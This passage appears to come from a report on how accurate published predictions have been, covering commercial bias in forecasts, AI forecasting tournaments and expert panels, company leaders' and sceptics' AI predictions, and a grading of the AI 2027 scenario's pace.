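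The clearest evidence in economics comes from a 1990 study by Takatoshi Ito, cited by Laster and colleagues, which found that forecasters leaned towards exchange rates that would benefit their employers. Ito called this "wishful expectations" and could not tell whether the forecasters were fooling themselves or serving the company. Laster and colleagues looked for the same bias in growth forecasts and found almost none. In five of their six categories of employer, the average forecast was within a tenth of a percentage point of the consensus. But they did not group employers by how much they gain from growth, so they could have missed a real bias.

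Commentators can also affect what they are predicting. In 2008 the television host Jim Cramer told viewers that the investment bank Bear Stearns was "fine" and that they should not move their money. It collapsed a week later. Cramer later suggested that a more negative answer would have caused a panic. Smith and Wooten use this as an example of bad punditry, and Cramer's defence makes it worse, because viewers can't treat a reassurance as a forecast if commentators give it to prevent a panic.

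A grader can check for commercial bias by looking at the direction of a forecaster's errors. An unbiased forecaster's misses should fall on both sides about equally, so the chance that nine or more of ten would favour the forecaster's product is about 1%. Elon Musk's predictions about cars, few of which came true on time, are consistent with commercial bias, but people who build things are often too optimistic about deadlines even when they have nothing to sell. A better test would compare forecasters who have a commercial interest with those who don't, on the same questions. It would be worth running on the leaders of AI companies.

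Forecasts that consistently lean one way aren't always dishonest. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* offers a simpler explanation, that errors in one direction may harm a forecaster more than errors in the other. For example, a shop that loses more from empty shelves than from leftover stock has good reason to plan for high demand. That planning figure becomes misleading when a roundup presents it as the shop's honest expectation.

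### The case for being interesting

Many editors don't claim that accuracy is their main aim. In 2026, Breakingviews put being interesting first, describing its list in The Daily Star as an attempt to sketch "thought-provoking and perhaps unexpected scenarios". Thomson Reuters gave a similar justification for the 2016 collection: "Right or wrong, the goal is to offer intelligent and provocative ideas and opinions."

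A bold prediction can be useful even if it is probably wrong. One of the 2016 predictions, made months before the referendum, was that the UK would leave the European Union, and voters chose to leave. Suppose leaving would cost a company $1 million, and $50,000 of preparation would prevent the loss. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of leaving is above 5%. If the chance were 10%, the prediction would have a 90% chance of being wrong, but the company would still be right to prepare.

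Provocative forecasts can also be useful when averaged. In the example of the ten forecasters, four people give answers they think unlikely, but the average of all ten is 2%, the best estimate. This works only if the bold forecasts fall evenly on both sides of that estimate. But writers of different lists often make the same bold prediction, as several did about bitcoin and peace in Ukraine in 2025.

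Anyone who accepts this defence should not treat a roundup as a forecast. It would make little sense to consider a prediction more credible because it appears on two lists, as the Council of the European Union's researchers do. It would be better to judge a list by whether it drew attention to something important that readers were not already considering than by its hit rate. By that standard Breakingviews did quite well in 2025, since its columnists had foreseen a clash between Trump and the bond markets and Alphabet's purchase of the cybersecurity firm Wiz. Mouynes applied a similar test to the outlooks of banks and other institutions, and most of them failed it.

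Editors who say their predictions are meant to provoke would also have to stop claiming accuracy when it suits them. After publishing its 2016 list, Thomson Reuters said that, judging by past performance, many of the 38 predictions would be "dead on". If the aim is to provoke, a few correct predictions out of 38 are not evidence of foresight.

A prediction needs a rough probability even when it is meant as a warning. If Britain had only a 2% chance of leaving, the $50,000 of preparation would be a waste, and the company cannot tell from a prediction without a number whether the writer meant 2% or 60%. Adding "we think this is about 15% likely" would make a column a little less dramatic. Vox's writers have shown that a publication can include numbers and still be readable.

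### Have published gradings changed anyone's behaviour?

The evidence is anecdotal and mostly discouraging. Thomson Reuters admitted that Breakingviews had wrongly predicted oil at $80 a barrel in 2015. The 2016 list predicted $80 again, and oil again fell short. After its worst-ever tally in 2025, the Financial Times published another twenty yes-or-no predictions without probabilities. The Breakingviews columnists reviewed their hits and misses for 2025, expected more of both in 2026, and called the process "stimulating, and hopefully entertaining".

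A few writers try to learn from their mistakes. In City A.M.'s *Here are all the predictions I got wrong in 2018*, a columnist cites Tetlock's advice to reflect on past predictions and admits he or she repeatedly expected Theresa May to fall as prime minister. But reviewing mistakes doesn't show that the next year's predictions were better. To test that, a researcher would need to compare writers' predictions before and after someone began grading them, ideally alongside those of similar writers whom nobody graded.

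Grading could also make predictions worse by encouraging vagueness. In the example of the failing bank, the vague prediction becomes the better choice once the audience remembers misses. A grader can prevent this by giving vague predictions no credit. With the same made-up points, a firm prediction is then the better choice whenever the writer thinks the event is more likely than not.

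## How accurate were structured forecasts of AI progress?

AI progress has been hard to forecast, even for people who answered fixed questions and were scored on their answers. They made large errors, mostly because they underestimated progress.

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest to forecast scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI experts and superforecasters both forecast scores that were too low. On tests such as MATH, a set of hard math problems, the true score fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". Superforecasters from the company Hypermind missed by the widest margins, while the Metaculus community and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. By the second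 year, machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

### The 2022 tournament, scored in 2025

Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages of discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

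By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
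| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of the figures in each column, or about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. These numbers exaggerate the failure because the results share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. Anyone who didn't foresee that would have missed all four.

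The experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on the AI questions in the table, but further off on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, and they were closer only where progress was fast. The AI experts' lead may therefore reflect specialists' optimism about technology as much as foresight.

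Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough that it could be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that never happened or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

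The organisers also wanted to know whether short-run accuracy shows whose long-run forecasts to believe. It did not, as the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. Neither people who worry a great deal about AI nor people who don't can cite these scores in their favour. The test had only 38 questions, and the next set of answers will come in 2030. One question due then is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

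### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The superforecasters of 2022 were sceptical about AI. People with the opposite leaning answered a survey that AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, count 421 respondents after filtering, most of whom AI Digest found through its newsletter and posts on X.

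Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analysed the results. About three-quarters of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents forecast the best score on each of five benchmarks at the end of 2025, as well as some effects outside the laboratory. Some also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer.

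| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixes to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
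| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. The median was close on four of the five, and the 80% ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, which is nearly perfect calibration. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing, so the 86% may apply to the old figure.)

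The overall median forecast of 40% was nearly exact partly by luck, because the errors of two groups offset each other. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

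On Cybench, some respondents reasoned that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because skill at hacking might bring scrutiny. Others called the benchmark hard but did not check how fast scores had been rising. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents' predictions were too high, partly because they expected scores to rise quickly towards the maximum, as scores on many benchmarks do.

The forecasts were least accurate for revenue. Annualised revenue is a recent month's income multiplied by twelve, and the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's income in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the corrected figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times. Even people who expected machines to replace all human workers within a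 few years did not expect growth that fast.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the official risk ratings of its models. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 = 0.26,

about what a person who always says 50% would get. Many respondents doubted that a model could give real help to people with only basic training, and they were wrong.

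Respondents' views about the long run again had little to do with their accuracy. Those who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the five benchmarks slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

### The expert panel and its targets

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Every month the institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute repeats some questions to see how views change.

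*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. A median alone therefore does not show how wide the spread is. Most of the forecasts were also far below what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared the forecasts with events in October 2026. The next table combines the outcomes in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, with those in two of the Forecasting Research Institute's own posts, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

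| Question | Panel's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems, 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| The same benchmark, end of 2030 | 33% (median expert) | Passed five years early |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
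| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

Panelists gave their LiveCodeBench forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected for 2030.

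A commenter on the institute's post objected that the hard set contained only 15 problems. Each of the four leading models had solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the experts' forecast of 14% was about two problems, and 53% is eight. A model whose true ability was 14% would solve at least five by luck about one time in 20, and at least eight almost never. The benchmark is a rough measure, but the experts' forecast was clearly too low.

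On FrontierMath, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. Oddly, the AI Digest respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, even though they answered more than half a year earlier. One possible reason is that they started from OpenAI's own figure for o3, about 24%, while Epoch AI measured no more than 18.7% for the same model.

The time estimates come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. All three groups of panelists expected this to reach 3 to 3.5 hours by December. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October thought that forecast was on track.

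Panelists have since come to expect faster progress, and the superforecasters' views shifted most. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. For example, their median date for AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks is 2028, while the experts' is 2030.

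Forecasts of AGI are still distant. The institute's definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. Together the two figures imply only about a

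0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

chance by 2050. Nobody can score this yet, and the panel's record on one-year questions is a reason to suspect that it is too low.

Broader scenarios will be harder to score. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, reported a 23% chance that by 2030 AI would write Pulitzer-worthy novels, compress years of research into days and outcompete any software engineer, among other feats. Graders may disagree if AI manages the research and engineering but not the novels. A commenter also disputed whether the post's summary of the forecast matched the survey's answers.

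### A Millennium Prize problem, 28 years early

The largest miss was in mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports AI Impacts' 2024 survey of people who had published at top AI venues. According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, was about 2054.

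In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that solves one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds more open problems by October.

A median of 2054 does not mean that researchers thought an earlier date impossible. If they saw the same chance in every year, a 50% chance over 30 years implies

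1 − 0.5^(1.75 ÷ 30) ≈ 4%

by September 2026. A 4% event is a large surprise but not an unheard-of one. The estimate had also failed to move forward since the previous survey. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that respondents in 2023 put such a solution 27 years away, or around 2050.

Other forecasters were more accurate, but still not very accurate. In 2025, the expert panel estimated a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls that forecast "woefully off".

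In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The question's precise resolution criteria require an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, which can take years. Some of the forecast delay therefore reflects publication time, and a forecaster who foresaw the September result could reasonably have given a later date.

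Unlike a tournament, AI Impacts chose its survey respondents for their publications, not for any record of accurate forecasting. The survey results have also been unstable. VentureBeat notes that the median predicted date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. That is a large change for one year, even one that included the release of ChatGPT.

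### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd attributes his early errors partly to not knowing which of two trends would continue. AI systems began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether they would keep that pace or return to the older one. Todd often forecast halfway between the two.

Suppose the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months on the old trend and every four months on the new one. Starting from one hour, it would reach about 11 hours after two years on the old trend and 64 hours on the new one. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 5.5 months would predict 21 hours. If the new trend holds, that is a third of the true figure, even though the assumed doubling time was off by only six weeks.

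Forecasting between the slower and faster trends is usually sensible, because many sudden accelerations fade. One miss of this kind would be weak evidence about a forecaster's judgment. But forecasters had already been too low in Steinhardt's contest and in the 2022 tournament, so they should have given more weight to the faster trend.

Todd's other error was to treat benchmark scores as if they rose by a fixed number of points. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in six months, adding another 5 points every six months gives a forecast of 20% a year later. If the score is doubling every six months, it will be 40%. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

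A score can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, so forecasters often use the odds of a correct answer, which are the score divided by the share of wrong answers. FrontierMath's rise from 2% to 40.7% multiplied these odds by about 34, and its rise from 40.7% to 94% multiplied them by about 23. The later rise, which took roughly nine months, was bigger in points but slightly smaller on the odds scale. A forecaster using odds would have found 2026 much less surprising.

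Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. This is one person's account of a few questions, and it is easier to find a trend that fits once the results are known. Epoch AI's analyst made the opposite mistake in May 2025, reading too much into o3's sudden jump and predicting that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by December.

Inexperience with this kind of question probably explains much of the superforecasters' early inaccuracy. They earned their reputations on geopolitical questions, where expecting little change was often accurate because governments usually survive and borders seldom move. The same expectation leads to large errors when a quantity doubles several times during the forecast period. The superforecasters' larger revisions since 2025 fit this explanation, since people who had relied on the wrong base rate would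 have the most to correct.

Mathematics had no trend to extend because no AI had solved a problem at that level. Todd expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding new ideas, but the benchmarks could not measure how wide it was.

### What forecasters got right or overestimated

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. This was easier to predict than the benchmark results, because big economies usually don't change much over a year or two. Forecasters could also be right about this and still miss on revenue. Even $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of American GDP, so AI companies can double their revenue several times before it shows up in national figures.

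The AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, more than three times the actual share. Some who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to push the figure up. Epoch AI's analyst thinks many people chose a round number, which is plausible when the true value is below 1%. But the respondents were close on benchmarks and too high on public concern, as one would expect of people who follow AI closely and assume that others do too.

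Forecasters who predict AI's technical progress well may still predict its social effects poorly. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters did well on capabilities by trusting straight lines on logarithmic graphs, but did much worse on politics and culture. Forecasters have no such line to extend when predicting whether the US and China will negotiate over AI, or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash.

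## How accurate were informal predictions about AI?

Few of the people who lead public debate about AI enter forecasting tournaments. Company leaders make predictions in interviews, sceptics publish yearly lists, and a few writers write detailed stories about the next few years. Structured forecasters mostly underestimated progress. The company leaders in this section expected too much too soon, while the sceptics did well on robots and jobs but badly on mathematics.

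### What three company leaders predicted

At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on his blog that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. *Review of past predictions*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, quotes Elon Musk's guess from April 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year".

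| Prediction | Due | By the due date | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of "the code" | June to September 2025 | No, almost certainly not even at Anthropic | Over 80% at Anthropic by May |
| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all of it | March 2026 | Only for some engineers at AI companies | No count for the whole industry |
| Altman: first agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | In programming, hardly elsewhere | No large effect on employment |
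| Musk: AI "probably" smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | No | In parts of mathematics, arguably |

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Six months later, a column in The Information described the prediction as being about "all code", and in that form it clearly failed. The most generous reading is that he meant Anthropic's own code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. The share had almost certainly not reached 90% by September 2025, so the prediction was probably at least eight months late even at the company with the most reason to use Claude.

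A share of code also says little about how much work AI has taken over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If Claude writes 80% of that, the amount people write themselves is

8 × 0.2 = 1.6

times what it used to be, so they would be writing more code by hand than before. If Claude's share is 90%, the figure in a headline from The Decoder, they would be writing 0.8 times as much. Either way, most of Claude's code is additional code, and some of it may be tests and small tools that nobody would have written otherwise.

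Amodei's twelve-month prediction is harder to score, because "may" is consistent with any outcome. Fortune (2026) reported in January that leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said AI wrote all of their code. One of them, Anthropic's Boris Cherny, expected most of the industry to see similar figures "in the coming months", and other computer work to follow. He repeated Amodei's prediction almost a year later, with a vaguer deadline.

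Whether Altman's prediction was right also depends on how a grader reads it. Newport says in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that no equivalent of the coding agents appeared for other kinds of work. ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's general-purpose agent, once spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. But Altman wrote only of the "first" agents, and programmers were paying for them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) quotes an Anthropic announcement from September 2025 that its agent Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year. A fair grader would count the prediction as correct for programming but not for other work.

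Musk's prediction was wrong by its deadline on any ordinary reading, which fits his wider record, in which 7 of 43 predictions came true on time. It looks less absurd a year later. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that in July 2026 AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about which systems of polynomials can be reversed. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September. But Conover (2026) reported in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that OpenAI used thousands of agents on that problem, and a large team of agents beating every mathematician at one problem is not the same as one system being smarter than any one person at everything.

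It is too early to score another of Amodei's predictions. At the same event in March 2025, he said he was 70 or 80% confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would arrive in two, three or "maybe four" years. He deserves credit for giving a probability, which few pundits do, but his deadline is unclear. His 2025 prediction allows until 2029, while Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), a summary of a January 2026 discussion, reports that he kept to a prediction of 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade.

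Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That may be a fair description of his long-run view, but the margin is very wide compared with his predictions of what will happen in three to six months.

### The sceptics' scorecards

Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. A year later, Marcus counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, a 94% hit rate, higher than for any of the year-ahead lists from the press.

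Most of these predictions were easy, though. Nine of the 17 were that something would "continue", such as copyright lawsuits, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) or OpenAI's habit of showing products long before releasing them. If each of the 17 had a 95% chance of coming true, anyone making them would expect to get about 16 right. A few were harder. Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and none did. Marcus also deserves credit for predicting that AGI would not arrive in 2025, since Musk and others predicted that it would.

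Marcus and Altman made opposite predictions about agents, yet both can claim to have been right. Marcus expected agents to be far from reliable "except possibly in very narrow use cases". The success of coding agents fits that exception, and it also fits Altman's prediction, which was only about the "first" agents.

The count of 16 leaves out the less confident predictions, and at least one of those failed. Marcus wrote that 2025 "could well be the year" when the valuations of the big AI companies began to fall. OpenAI's rose from $300 billion in the spring to $500 billion in October. Marcus had also admitted to being "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024. In the list for 2026, Marcus nevertheless predicts that people will remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, though valuations may rise before they fall. Marcus also expects to do worse this time, because the field has become less stagnant.

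The worst miss was in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict how fast AI would advance in the field, and Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Fourteen months later, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Marcus had also dismissed predictions that AI would soon do Nobel-calibre science, because that requires "sound logic, reliable causal reasoning, and originality". The mathematical results are strong evidence against his objections about logic and originality. The essay's point that people still choose the research goals held up better, since OpenAI picked the Navier–Stokes problem for its agents.

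On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he has scored them every January since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judges that they "held up pretty well", though he was a little too optimistic. Many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

The format of Brooks's predictions makes them hard to get wrong. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, or not in his lifetime, by which he means not before 2050. The tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* have 43 entries, and only nine include a date by which something will happen. The others can fail only if a technology arrives early. For example, Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. They made up less than 8.5% in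 2025, so the prediction is safe. It would have been just as correct with 2022 as the date, and he admits that even 2027 was probably "wildly optimistic".

Brooks's record still has some value, because the people he was arguing with had predicted that the technology would arrive early. He predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Waymo, Google's sister company, was in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks marked his prediction correct eighteen months early, which is a little hasty, but ten cities is far short of 50.

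Another of Brooks's predictions is more open to dispute. He wrote that no major American city would have driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Most Waymo passengers would say that they already use such a service. Brooks uses the label "hemming and hawing" for technologies that seem to have arrived early but depend on people behind the scenes. He points out that Waymo's remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and that gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. His distinction is reasonable, but an outside grader who used the passengers' definition would mark the prediction wrong.

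Brooks did better than most on the timing of language models, though partly by luck. He predicted that people would agree on the "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, and that the key paper already existed. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and the research paper behind it dates from 2017. He says he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

### A scenario that ran late

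*AI 2027* is a detailed story about AI progress, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of its writers, graded its predictions for 2025 by asking how fast reality was moving compared with the story. For a single event, their measure works roughly like this:

pace = time the story allowed ÷ time it actually took

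In the story, a leading AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication, so progress was about one third as fast as predicted. Measuring pace is fairer to a scenario than using a hit rate, which would give zero both to an event that came a month late and to one that never came.

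In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, with results from 58% to 66% depending on how they averaged the categories. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower estimate of 65%, which makes their grading more believable than most self-grading. In July a preliminary update raised that estimate to about 75%.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
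|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

The score for one important measure, the longest software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, depends on which version of the forecast is graded. The length of that task grew at 1.04 times the pace in the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the originally published graph, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the better score for the forecast that readers saw in 2025, and 1.04 is the better score for what the writers believed.

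Kokotajlo and Lifland marked most of the qualitative predictions in their scenario as on pace. AI 2027 predicted that computer-using agents would struggle to become widely used, and that coding agents would begin to act more like employees, taking instructions through Slack or Teams. Kokotajlo and Lifland judged the prediction about coding agents right in spirit, although few people used agents that way.

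A pace of 65% moves the dates considerably. January 2027, when the decisive year begins in the story, was 21 months after publication, and at 65% those months take

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months,

which ends in December 2027. The end of the story's decisive year moves to the middle of 2029. At 75%, the same calculation gives August 2027 and December 2028. The writers expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow down, so in February they thought somewhat later dates were likelier.

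Todd points out that the scenario showed the course of events the writers thought most likely, not their median forecast, and the two can differ by years. If a forecaster gives 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and 40% to later years, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%. The writers therefore always thought events would probably move more slowly than in the scenario. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

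### One hit in five

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website's running list of AI predictions. On 15 August, it listed one of five settled forecasts as correct and seven others as still open. The correct one was a bet by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the misses were the predictions by Amodei, Altman and Musk.

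The fourth and oldest miss came in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The number of radiologists in the US rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage, which following Hinton's advice would have made worse.

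The headcount shows that the advice was bad, but it does not test the prediction. A program could read scans better than radiologists without replacing them, since hospitals also need people to talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility. To grade Hinton's prediction, someone would need to compare the accuracy of programs and radiologists in 2021. AI Forecast Ledger's evidence for this verdict also got weaker in August, when the site replaced the headcount at the top of the entry with a projection that the number of radiologists will grow by 25.7% by 2055. That projection is also a forecast, so the site should not use it to settle an earlier one.

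By its own description, the site logs the "loudest" predictions, which lowers the score. Suppose company leaders make 15 modest predictions, each with a 60% chance of coming true, and five sensational ones, each with a 20% chance. Ten of the 20 should come true, a hit rate of 50%. A site that records only the five sensational predictions should find one hit, and a reader could mistake that 20% for the leaders' overall hit rate.

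The sample is also tiny. Someone who is right half the time would get at most one of five predictions right about 19% of the time, and a sixth settled prediction, if correct, would have raised the site's score from 20% to 33%. All five settled predictions were about AI achieving something, so the list doesn't yet include any mistakes by sceptics. The only clearly sceptical prediction on the list, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that human-level AI is about a decade away, and nobody can settle that for years.

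### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the site. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, as did Todd, by his own account. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. A reader who had taken the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

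In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best figure at the time was about five hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours and called the forecast much too conservative. Cotra also warned that the new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few long tasks. The forecast was probably too low, but the March estimate alone is not enough to prove it.

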